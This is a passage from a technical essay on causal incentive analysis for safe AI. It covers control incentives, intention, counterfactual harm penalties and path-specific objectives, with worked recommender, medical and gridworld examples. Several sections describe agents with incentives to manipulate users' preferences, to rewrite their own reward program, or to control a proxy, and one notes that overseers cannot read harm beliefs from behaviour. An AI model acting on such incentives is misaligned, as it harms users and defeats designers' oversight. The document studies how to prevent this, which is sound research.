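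The condition must hold for every optimal policy, because an agent that could do equally well without going through $X$ does not need $X$. But it only needs to hold for one context $pa$ that sometimes occurs and one alternative $d$.

Carey and colleagues note that this condition is equivalent to a nonzero *natural indirect effect*, a quantity from the statistics of mediation. To see why, suppose the optimal policy picks the decision $d^*$ in context $pa$. The natural indirect effect of moving from $d^*$ to $d$ through $X$ is

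$$E[U_{d^*, X_d} - U_{d^*, X_{d^*}} \mid pa].$$

The first term is the left-hand side of the control condition and the second is the utility the agent actually gets, so the two differ exactly when the effect is not zero. The effect is "indirect" because the decision's other influences on utility stay as they were. It is "natural" because $X$ takes the value each person would have had under $d$, instead of one value an experimenter sets for everybody. For the lecturer, the effect is minus 20 points.

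Everitt and colleagues explain this more concretely by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and another that affects it in every other way. The agent has an incentive to control $X$ if the first copy makes a difference to utility. For the recommender, the first copy would be the posts that shape users' opinions, and the second would be the posts on which the platform counts clicks. Where someone can build such an arrangement, the incentive can be measured, as it was when auditors recoloured cars in the video footage but left the driving unchanged.

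### Two models with the same experiments and different incentives

Sometimes nobody can build the two-copy arrangement, as in the earlier example of a recanting witness. Let $D$ be the recommender's choice of posts, $W$ whether the user's visit is long, and $X$ an opinion that copies $W$. The recommender gets $U = 1$ if $X = W$ and 0 otherwise, so $W$ affects $U$ both directly and through $X$. Let the noise $\varepsilon$ be a fair coin flip, with $W = \varepsilon$ in the first model and $W = \varepsilon \text{ XOR } D$ in the second.

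The agent gets 1 in both models whatever it does. Suppose it chooses $D = 0$, and consider what would have happened if $X$ alone had behaved as though $D$ were 1.

| Model | $\varepsilon$ | $W$ | $X_1$ | $U$ | $U_{X_1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W = \varepsilon$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $W = \varepsilon$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $W = \varepsilon \text{ XOR } D$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $W = \varepsilon \text{ XOR } D$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

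In the first model the two utilities always agree, so $X$ carries no incentive. In the second, expected utility falls from 1 to 0, and the same happens if the agent chooses $D = 1$. A randomising agent also loses some expected utility for at least one alternative, so $X$ carries the incentive under every optimal policy.

No experiment on the four variables can distinguish the models. Whatever the value of $D$, both models make $W$ 0 or 1 with equal probability, $X$ equal to $W$, and utility 1. If an experimenter sets $X$, utility is 1 half the time in both models. Setting $W$ makes the models identical. Because $W$ is a recanting witness, neither assuming independent noise nor giving every mechanism its own inputs would settle the question.

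The expected utility of a policy is an interventional quantity, so two models that agree on every experiment also have the same optimal policies. For instance, adding a bonus of 0.1 for choosing $D = 1$ makes that the only optimal choice in both. Once the results of all the experiments are known, learning whether $X$ carries an incentive therefore cannot improve a prediction of what an optimal agent will do. Carey wants incentive concepts to predict unsafe behaviour and also to describe how an agent arrives at its optimal behaviour, but only the second aim needs counterfactuals. Counterfactuals can still affect behaviour if a designer rewrites the objective to remove the incentive, because the rewritten reward may depend on $U_{X_d}$.

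The incentive is often easier to identify. If every path from the decision to utility runs through $X$, then $U_{X_d}$ equals $U_d$, and a trial of decision $d$ is enough to identify it. If there are other paths but no variable like $W$, the designer can calculate the incentive from two ordinary experiments using the formula for the simple mediated effect, provided they accept the formula's untested assumption about independence between worlds.

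### What the causal graph can rule out

A designer may not need the number. Carey and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility. They call this a *graphical criterion* because it uses only the diagram's arrows.

One half of the proof shows that a missing path removes the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ for every setting of the noise, so forcing $X$ to that value changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to utility, forcing $X$ to any value does not change utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ in every individual case, so there is no need to estimate a counterfactual average.

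For the other half, they take any graph that has the path and build a model that has the incentive. Each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets 1. Had $X$ behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, utility would have been 0. This shows only that some model with these arrows has the incentive. The model that describes the real system may not have it, and Carey lists as an open question how often the incentive is present when the graph permits it. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

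The other three properties have criteria of the same kind. An observation can have value to the agent only if it still carries information about utility once the decision and the other observations are known. A variable can have a response incentive only if a directed path leads from it to such an observation. Carey applies this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the example, race influences which school a person attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender has no effect on grades. An optimal predictor can ignore gender but may need the high school, so it may respond to race. If the university removes the high school from the inputs, the graph rules out a response incentive on either race or gender.

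A variable has value of control only if a directed path runs from it to utility after deleting arrows into the decision from observations that the agent can ignore. The weather meets this condition for Mr Jones but fails the one for an instrumental control incentive, because no path leads from the sprinkler to the weather.

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at another. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens on 9 and 9, so the agent has an incentive to control the second digit only if the first is 9. A designer can still rule out incentives by examining one decision at a time and treating the others as chance events, because a missing path then means there is no incentive, whatever policy governs the other decisions.

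This analysis assumes that the graph is known, and experiments alone cannot establish it. In the first of the two models above, no arrow runs from $D$ to $W$, so the criterion rules out an incentive to control $X$; the second model includes that arrow. A trial that finds no effect of $D$ on $W$ is consistent with both models, so it does not justify deleting the arrow. Knowledge of how the system works can justify it. Carey points out that the relevant arrows often follow from the designer's choices about the agent and its objective. For example, a designer who rewards a recommender according to a fixed model of a user's earlier tastes wrote the scoring rule, and so knows that the user's current opinions are not an input to it.

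Whether a diagram shows a control incentive also depends on what the designer treats as the agent. Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram shows a decision that optimizes the reward, the path to the reward runs through the future state of the environment, so there can be an incentive to control that state. There is no such incentive if the decision optimizes only the estimate, because the future state is then off the path. The physical system is the same in both diagrams, and any harm it does to the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. The absence of an incentive in a diagram is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself. Carey and colleagues also warn that an agent with no incentive to control one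 variable may still control a proxy for it.

### Intention and side effects

An incentive concerns what a decision could achieve through a variable. Intention concerns the reason for the choice. Carey sets out a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) that asks whether the agent would have settled for a worse policy had the effect on $X$ been guaranteed. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy the agent chose and $\pi'$ one with lower expected utility. The agent intends to influence $X$ if

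$$E_{\pi'}[U_{X_{\pi^*}}] \geq E_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where $X_{\pi^*}$ is the value $X$ would take under the chosen policy. If the guarantee has to cover several variables, the agent intends to influence each of them, provided that none could be left out. For the lecturer, putting the lecture online while keeping attendance as it would be offline gives 90 points, since the student attends and also has the recording. That beats 80, so the lecturer keeps the lecture offline for the sake of attendance.

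Carey also tests the reverse, whether the chosen policy would do no better than $\pi'$ if it lost its effect on $X$. The lecturer passes this test too, because an offline lecture with the attendance it would have online gives 60, less than the 70 from putting it online.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on something it does not intend to influence. Suppose that running a factory earns its operator 3 but pollutes a river, and that the pollution costs the operator 1 in fines. The operator runs the factory and gets 2. If the factory had run but the river had stayed clean, the operator would have got 3, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the river. But the pollution only costs the operator money, and the operator does not intend to pollute under either test. The control condition holds whenever utility would be different, even if it would be higher, so it also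 covers influence that the agent would rather not have.

Carey credits Ward and colleagues (2024) with the first graphical criterion for intention, and extends it to the reverse test. Both kinds of intention require the same directed path as the control incentive. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, present intention and the control incentive together as ways to describe a recommender that manipulates its users' preferences. Intention has the same identification problem as the control incentive. In the two models with the bonus of 0.1, an agent that chooses $D = 1$ passes the reverse test for $X$ when $W = \varepsilon \text{ XOR } D$ and fails it when $W = \varepsilon$.

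An agent can also change a variable without using it as a means. A recommender may show persuasive videos that users would have clicked on anyway, and their preferences may shift as a by-product. For such cases the revised version of Carey and colleagues' paper adds the *impact incentive*. The designer picks a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure of distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c$. In essence, $X$ has an impact incentive if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves it further than the threshold from where the baseline would have left it:

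$$E[\delta(X_\pi, X_{\pi'})] > c.$$

The graph allows this whenever the decision affects both $X$ and some utility, even if $X$ has no effect on utility. The distance compares the same person in two worlds, so experiments generally cannot measure it. Carey observes that a designer could instead compare the overall distribution of $X$ under the two policies, which experiments can measure. That version would not detect the reversals in model B.

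Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has a further complication. Carey evaluates it in a model of what the agent believes, while an incentive depends on how the world actually works, and an agent might have no beliefs about the counterfactuals in question. Carey, Fox and Everitt present a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which states that if an agent adapts optimally to every local change in its environment, its behaviour is enough to reconstruct a causal model of that environment. But the reconstructed model predicts only the effects of interventions, and Carey sees less reason to expect agents to have answers to cross-world questions. He concludes that measuring the strength of these incentives from realistic data will require assuming some form of independence or finding definitions that are easier to test.

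## Counterfactual harm: the case that safe agents must compare worlds

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) argues that safe agents need a penalty for harm in their objective. With this penalty, the best action can differ between two environments even when every experiment gives the same results in both. Control incentives, by contrast, can differ between two environments in which the same actions are optimal.

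Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 per cent survive. They argue that doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after it would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

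### Harm relative to a default action

Philosophers call the underlying idea the *counterfactual comparative account* of harm. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. To turn this into a number, Richens and colleagues pick a default action $\bar a$, such as giving a placebo. Let $a$ be the action taken, $x$ the circumstances it cannot affect, $y$ the outcome, and $U$ the utility of the person affected. The harm is

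$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The probability describes how this same person would have fared under the default, given what happened to them. Because of the maximum, cases in which the default would have been no better add nothing to the harm. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, $b$. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm or benefit before acting.

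Richens and colleagues suppose that three independent traits determine whether a patient recovers under each of the two treatments. Half the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Multiplying these shares gives the following split.

| Compared with no treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
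|---|---|---|
| survives either way | 50% | 40% |
| lives only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| dies only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| dies either way | 20% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which is the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

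$$E[U \mid a,x] - E[U \mid \bar a,x] = E[b \mid a,x] - E[h \mid a,x].$$

The reason is that any gain or loss equals its positive part minus its negative part. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that brings an equal amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, they replace $U$ with the *harm-penalised utility*

$$V(a,x,y) = U(a,x,y) - \lambda\, h(a,x,y),$$

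where $\lambda$ is the agent's *harm aversion*. An agent with this objective wants $1+\lambda$ units of benefit for each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so any positive $\lambda$ favours treatment 1.

Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the \$80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if its risk aversion is high enough, because it treats the market's swings as if its own actions had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone makes the trade if $\lambda$ exceeds about 12, and otherwise multiplies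 the investment by 20.

Alice's assistant could measure the harm it caused because market data show what the original investment would have earned, but a patient's records don't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

### The theorem on factual objectives

A designer could try to avoid counterfactuals by giving a lower reward for deaths after treatment 2 than for deaths after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such an objective *factual* because it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They accept that it may work in one environment, but prove that it will fail in another.

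"Counterfactual harm" defines an action as *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem requires that the default and at least two other actions overlap in value, meaning that the best outcome under each is better than the worst outcome under any other. If they do, then for any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make a strictly harmful policy optimal. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't prevent this.

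To see how the proof works, suppose that half the patients survive under the default and under each of two treatments. Survival under treatment 2 is independent of survival under the default, so treatment 2 kills half of those who would otherwise have lived, and its harm is one quarter. In one environment, treatment 1 changes nobody's outcome, as in model A, and its harm is 0. In the other, it reverses everybody's outcome, as in model B, and its harm is one half. The survival rates are the same in both environments, so a factual objective gives each treatment the same expected score in both and cannot change how it ranks them. But to avoid needless harm, it would have to rank treatment 1 above treatment 2 in the first environment and below it in the second. The full proof extends this to other utilities, and handles treatments that start with unequal harms by mixing one of them with the default.

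Richens and colleagues state the theorem for every factual objective, but in their proof the agent cannot choose the pure default. If it could, an objective that always ranks the default first would be an exception, because no action is harmful compared with itself, though an agent with that objective would never treat anyone.

The theorem does not apply to the harm-penalised utility when $\lambda$ is positive. The top-scoring action cannot be strictly harmful, because an action with at least as much expected utility and less expected harm would score higher. But this assumes that the expected harm is known. The two environments in the proof produce identical data, so an agent trained in either could not tell which one it was in, or which treatment would score higher on its own objective. The theorem shows that avoiding harm takes information that outcomes do not contain, but not how an agent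 could get it. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structural causal model. Where it does not, they suggest penalising an upper bound on the harm.

An overseer has a similar problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that nobody can infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how harmful the system believes its decisions are.

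### Applying the additivity test

The additivity test from Koch and Imai confirms that the harm term is a cross-world quantity. Let $y_0$ be a patient's outcome under the default and $y_1$ the outcome under treatment, with 1 for survival. The loss from treating minus the loss from the default is

$$\Delta(y_0,y_1) = y_0 - y_1 + \lambda \max\{0,\ y_0 - y_1\}.$$

A trial can rank the two options only if $\Delta(0,0)+\Delta(1,1)$ equals $\Delta(0,1)+\Delta(1,0)$. The first sum is 0 and the second is $\lambda$, so they are equal only when the penalty is zero. Giving different mechanisms different inputs doesn't help, because harm depends on one variable, the patient's outcome, under two settings. The loss would be additive if treatment never made anyone worse off, but then there would be no harm to penalise.

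A survival trial could not tell the two treatments apart. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and its survival rate would still be 80 per cent. The 10 per cent figure depends on allergy and robustness being independent. Harm is unidentifiable in this example only because nobody has measured which patients are allergic. If a reliable test identified them before treatment, the trial could record how many allergic patients survive untreated, and the harm could be calculated without assuming independence.

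### The dose experiment

Richens and colleagues tried out the penalty on the dose of aripiprazole, a drug for schizoaffective patients. They ran no new trial. They took a published model, fitted to the results of several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve on a standard scale at a dose of $a$ milligrams a day:

$$Y_a = \theta_1 a + \theta_2 f(a) + \varepsilon.$$

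The curve $f$ makes the benefit level off and then fall at higher doses. The coefficients $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ vary around averages of 0.937 and −1.156, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero.

Without a penalty, the best dose is 19.3 mg. With $\lambda = 100$ it falls to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the average improvement halves the calculated harm, and giving up 2 per cent removes 90 per cent of it.

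The trials did not show how any one patient would have done on a different dose. The model infers this by assuming that each patient's $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same at every dose, so $\varepsilon$ cancels in a comparison of two doses. It also treats the spread in $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ as differences between patients, although such terms in a meta-analysis usually represent differences between trials.

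These assumptions largely determine the result. With the fitted numbers, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is 10.4 points and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. If $\varepsilon$ instead had a standard deviation of 10 points and took a new, independent value at each dose, a trial that gives each patient one dose would produce the same results. But the expected harm would be about 2 points, some 400 times as large, and reducing the dose to 17.3 mg would lower it by about 1 per cent instead of about three quarters.

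The assumptions can even change which of two doses has the higher expected harm, while the distribution of outcomes at each dose stays the same. Richens and colleagues add a second noise term that makes untreated patients vary widely and shrinks as the dose rises. They report that an agent that penalises variance then picks a dose with less benefit and more harm than the dose with the highest average benefit. In this setting, penalising variance always lowers the dose. If a single noise term accounts for all the variation that depends on the dose, as their formula for harm assumes, lowering the dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg raises the expected harm from 0.10 to 0.14 points, which agrees with their report. If the added noise is instead independent of the patient's sensitivity to the drug, the same change lowers the expected harm from 0.87 to 0.63 points.

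### Choosing the default

The amount of harm also depends on the choice of default, which data cannot determine. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who ignores guidelines and fails to give treatment 1 with a passer-by who has no duty to help. In both cases the patient goes untreated, but the expected harm is 0.3 for the doctor, whose default is treatment 1, and zero for the passer-by, whose default is doing nothing.

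Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a default can hide obvious harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the prescribed drug causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the guideline treatment is the default, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, like the control group in a trial, and that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient usually means compared with no drug. This reply works for someone asking about a particular case, but an agent's designer has to choose the default in advance.

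In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues add that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a rule that minimises harm would prefer no treatment to treatment 2. The harm-penalised utility also counts benefits, so it favours treatment 2 over no treatment when $\lambda$ is below 3. Above 3, the agent withholds a treatment that would raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects more generally that when the outcome is death, counterfactual approaches usually lead to policies under which more people die.

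Rules that count the people harmed, such as the harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), have another difficulty when the default changes from one comparison to the next. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example about tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
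| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

However each patient's outcomes under the three options are related, at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment.

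The harm-penalised utility avoids the circle if the default stays fixed, because each option then has a single score. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also argues that counterfactual preferences in general can be coherent. But all three options have an average rank of 3.5, so if the ranks are the utilities, switching from the default harms some patients without raising average utility. The agent therefore stays with whichever option the designer made the default.

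### Preemption and the rival account

Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the formula gives Alice's theft a harm of zero. Philosophers call this *preemption*. Richens and colleagues deal with it by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still left him alone, as she in fact did. Bob would have kept his clubs, so the theft harmed him.

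The analyst then has to choose which causal paths to count, as well as the default. Suppose Alice steals \$1 from Bob and so stops Eve from stealing \$2. In another case, Alice kills Bob painlessly to stop Eve from torturing him to death. Both cases have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the theft. For the killing they count every path, because Alice killed Bob to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that analysts who study path-specific effects always have to say which one they want.

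Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below that level and the action caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, they may hold other variables at their actual values. In one of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver. If we hold fixed that the cars did not collide, the driver would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. They do not call the harm *strict*, because without the swerve the cars would have collided and the driver would have been worse off. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

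Richens and colleagues think the rival definition of harm is too broad. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore harmed the soldier under the rival definition, even though he could not have saved him. The harm even counts as strict, because the soldier would have been no worse off had the officer tried.

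The two accounts also give different figures for the original treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare every available action, take being cured as the default level, and find that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. Treatment 2 causes every death that follows it, since it kills patients before the disease can. Treatment 1 counts as the cause of a death only if treatment 2 would have saved the patient. Beckers and colleagues assume this is true for 80 per cent of the 20 per cent who die after treatment 1, which gives 16 per cent.

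That calculation assumes patients' responses to the two treatments are independent. If the patients who die after treatment 1 were exactly those with the allergy, treatment 2 would have saved none of them, and the figure would be zero. If none of them had the allergy, it would be 20 per cent. The survival rates would be the same in every case, so the rival definition also depends on a joint distribution that no trial measures.

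## Path-specific objectives: rewarding only some of an action's effects

To penalise harm, a designer has to say how good each outcome is for the person affected. Few designers could do this for someone's political views, and few users would want them to. Farquhar and colleagues leave such outcomes unscored. They reward the agent only for effects its actions have along causal paths that avoid the part of the world it should leave alone.

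### Robust and delicate state

The model runs in time steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a delicate state $Z_t$, such as a user's preferences, and a *robust state* $S_t$. The robust state covers what the designer is happy for the agent to influence, such as the user's loyalty to the platform. The agent then chooses an action $A_t$ and collects a reward. The next values of $S$ and $Z$ depend on their current values and the action.

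Writing a good reward function for a state can be difficult for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write one down. The law may forbid the agent from trying to influence the state, as when a trading system could profit by moving a market price. The reward may be unenforceable because, if $Z$ is the program that computes the reward, an agent that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it. Or the designers may want a division of labour, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

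Farquhar and colleagues allow the delicate state to change. Preferences may shift as a by-product of good service, and the proposal relies on such unintended shifts being mostly harmless.

### The objective and its reduced form

Let $a$ be an action the agent is considering at step 0, $\bar a$ the default action, and $\mathcal U$ the sum of all rewards. The agent assumes it will follow some policy $\pi$ at later steps. Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow from an action or a robust state into a later delicate state. In the altered model, an input along a cut arrow takes the value it would have had under $\bar a$, with the noise held fixed, while all other inputs still respond to $a$. The *path-specific objective* is $\mathcal U$ under $a$ minus $\mathcal U$ under $\bar a$, both computed in the altered model.

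This simplifies in three steps.

1. If the agent takes $\bar a$, every input has its default value whether or not its arrow is cut. The subtracted term is therefore the ordinary utility $\mathcal U_{\bar a}$, which is the same for every $a$.
2. If the agent takes $a$, the action reaches $Z_1$ only along a cut arrow, so $Z_1$ has its default value. $Z_2$ depends on $S_1$ and $A_1$ along cut arrows and on $Z_1$, which already has its default value, so $Z_2$ does too. The same reasoning covers every later step.
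3. The rewards and robust states respond to $a$, except that wherever they depend on the delicate state, they receive its default value.

The objective is therefore

$$\mathcal U_{a,\mathbf Z_{\bar a}} - \mathcal U_{\bar a},$$

where $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$ is the whole future course of the delicate state under the default action. To rank actions, the agent needs only the first term. It is the utility that would result if the user's preferences developed as they would have under the default while everything else followed from the agent's choice. In the altered graph no path leads from the action to the delicate state, so the graphical criterion rules out an incentive to control it.

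### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way always earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way runs beside a river, and a person is blocking it. Trying the short way does nothing while the person is on the path, and earns 10 if the person is in the river. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0.

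An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, earning 10. If the person's position is the delicate state and the objective holds it at its current value, on the path, then barging and taking the short way scores 0, because the score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the way. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it and earns 1.

The agent still responds to changes it did not seek. If the person falls into the river, the agent takes the short way, since the delicate state now starts there. Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short way on purpose, and its average return is 1.43. They compare the agents on a corrected score that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the error-prone one 0.9. The proposal is meant for cases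 where nobody knows how large the penalty should be, though in a world this simple the designer could have included it in the reward from the start.

The example avoids the identification problem because the person stays put unless the agent barges, so we know where the person would have been under the default.

### One time step

Suppose the agent acts once, the action affects $S_1$ and $Z_1$, and the reward $R$ then depends on the action and both states. There is no arrow between $S_1$ and $Z_1$. Given the state before the action, and assuming that all noise terms are independent, the expected value of the first term is

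$$\sum_{s,z} E[R_{a,s,z}]\;P(S_{1,a}=s)\;P(Z_{1,\bar a}=z).$$

Here $S_{1,a}$ is the value of $S_1$ under the chosen action, and $Z_{1,\bar a}$ is the value of $Z_1$ under the default. This extends the formula for the simple mediated effect to include the robust state, and ordinary experiments are again enough to estimate every factor.

The formula again relies on independence between worlds, which Farquhar and colleagues build into their model by requiring independent noise. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) explains that an experimenter could enforce this independence only by assigning the delicate state at random, and could then no longer observe how the action changes that state.

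### Two time steps

With a second step, the objective cannot be identified even if the noise is independent. The action affects $S_1$, and the designer wants to count the influence $S_1$ has on the reward directly or through later robust states, but exclude its influence through the next delicate state $Z_2$. So $S_1$ must take its value under $a$ on the routes that count and its value under $\bar a$ on the route through $Z_2$, which makes it a recanting witness. The objective then depends on the joint distribution of $S_{1,a}$ and $S_{1,\bar a}$, which no experiment samples.

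Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They write that experiments do not identify these effects "except for one time-step effects", and give $S_1$ as an example of the node responsible. (Their wording of the theorem has an extra negative, which reverses it. Avin and colleagues prove that the presence of a witness blocks identification.)

The missing probability can change which action the agent should take. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with two models, and the same numbers can describe a recommender system. Suppose a platform has three equally common types of user, and each visit is long or short depending on the posts.

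| User type | Model 1: default posts | Model 1: new posts | Model 2: default posts | Model 2: new posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | short | long | long | long |
| Second | long | short | long | short |
| Third | long | short | short | short |

In both models, two thirds of visits are long under the default posts and one third under the new ones. A long visit gives the user a taste for the topic (the delicate state), and a short visit does not. The user then always clicks if the visit was long or the taste is present, and otherwise clicks half the time. The two models give the same results in every experiment.

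To score the new posts, the designer combines each user's visit under the new posts with the taste the same user would have had under the default. In model 1, every user has a long visit under either the new posts or the default ones, so every user clicks in this calculation and the score is 1. In model 2, the third type has short visits under both, so the score is 5/6. The default posts score 5/6 in both models. If showing the new posts lowers their score by 0.1, the agent should show them in model 1 and avoid them in model 2. An agent that maximised actual clicks would choose the default posts in both models, since only two thirds of users click under the new ones.

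Longer tasks have more witnesses, because any robust state along the way can affect both a reward and a later delicate state. Shpitser's *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends the criterion to sequences of treatments with unrecorded common causes. In that setting, a group of variables linked by shared noise can act as the witness. Miles considers it extremely unlikely that experiments could identify analogues of the simple mediated effect when treatment varies over time.

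Deleting the arrow from $S_1$ to $Z_2$ would not generally help. The agent sees $S_1$ before choosing its next action, and that action can affect $Z_2$, so the excluded route would still run through $S_1$.

### Redrawing the paths or adding assumptions

A designer could instead change which paths count. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the criterion as a rule that each arrow leaving the action may carry the chosen action or the default, but not both. For the recommender, this leaves two options. The designer can count everything that follows from visit length, including its effect on taste, but then the agent can gain reward by lengthening visits to change tastes. Or the designer can treat visit length as delicate too, but then the agent gets no reward for keeping users interested. Experiments identify both objectives if the noise is independent, but neither is the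 one the designer wanted.

The designer needs a further assumption to keep the original objective. Farquhar and colleagues mention counterfactual independence, which they think a designer can assume in a simulated environment, and suggest that milder assumptions might give bounds. For a witness, counterfactual independence means that its responses to two actions are independent of each other. In the recommender, knowing how long a user would stay with the default posts would have to give no information about how long the same user would stay with the new ones. Two ninths of users would then have short visits under both, and the new posts would score 8/9. But people with time to spare probably stay longer whatever the platform shows them, so the assumption is hard to believe.

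Another option is to assume that the effect runs in only one direction. If no user stays longer for the new posts than for the default ones, model 1 is impossible and model 2 gives the answer. This assumption is enough only because a visit has two possible lengths. For a witness with three levels, *Mediation analysis in longitudinal intervention studies with an ordinal treatment-dependent confounder* finds that the same kind of assumption still leaves an unknown parameter, which the analyst has to vary to see how much the results depend on it. Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem.

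### Three substitutes for the missing distribution

In practice Farquhar and colleagues replace $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$ with an estimate $\bar z$, and compute the reward as though someone had set the delicate state to that value. The estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly. They propose three ways to get one. Applied to users who start without the taste, their methods give these scores, before the cost of 0.1:

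| Source of the user's taste | Information needed for it | New posts | Default posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user under the default, model 1 | Counterfactual | 1 | 5/6 |
| The same user under the default, model 2 | Counterfactual | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Policy baseline: a random draw from users under the default | Interventional | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| State baseline: a rule that gives half of users the taste | Associational, or a guess | 5/6 | 11/12 |
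| Fixed state: no taste, as now | One observation | 2/3 | 5/6 |

None of the substitutes uses the joint distribution, so each gives the same scores in both models. All of them favour the default posts, even before the cost is counted, whereas the exact objective favours the new posts in model 1 and ranks the two equally in model 2.

For the *policy baseline*, the designer chooses a trustworthy default policy and works out how the delicate state would develop under it from the current state. Farquhar and colleagues call this the most principled option, provided that someone can simulate the system well enough. A trial of the default policy could also supply the distribution of the delicate state. But a draw from that distribution is the taste of some user with the same starting position, and it carries no information about this user's visit. The resulting score measures how an action would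 perform if users kept their own visits but received tastes at random from a population under the default policy. Even the default posts score 17/18, when they would really earn 5/6.

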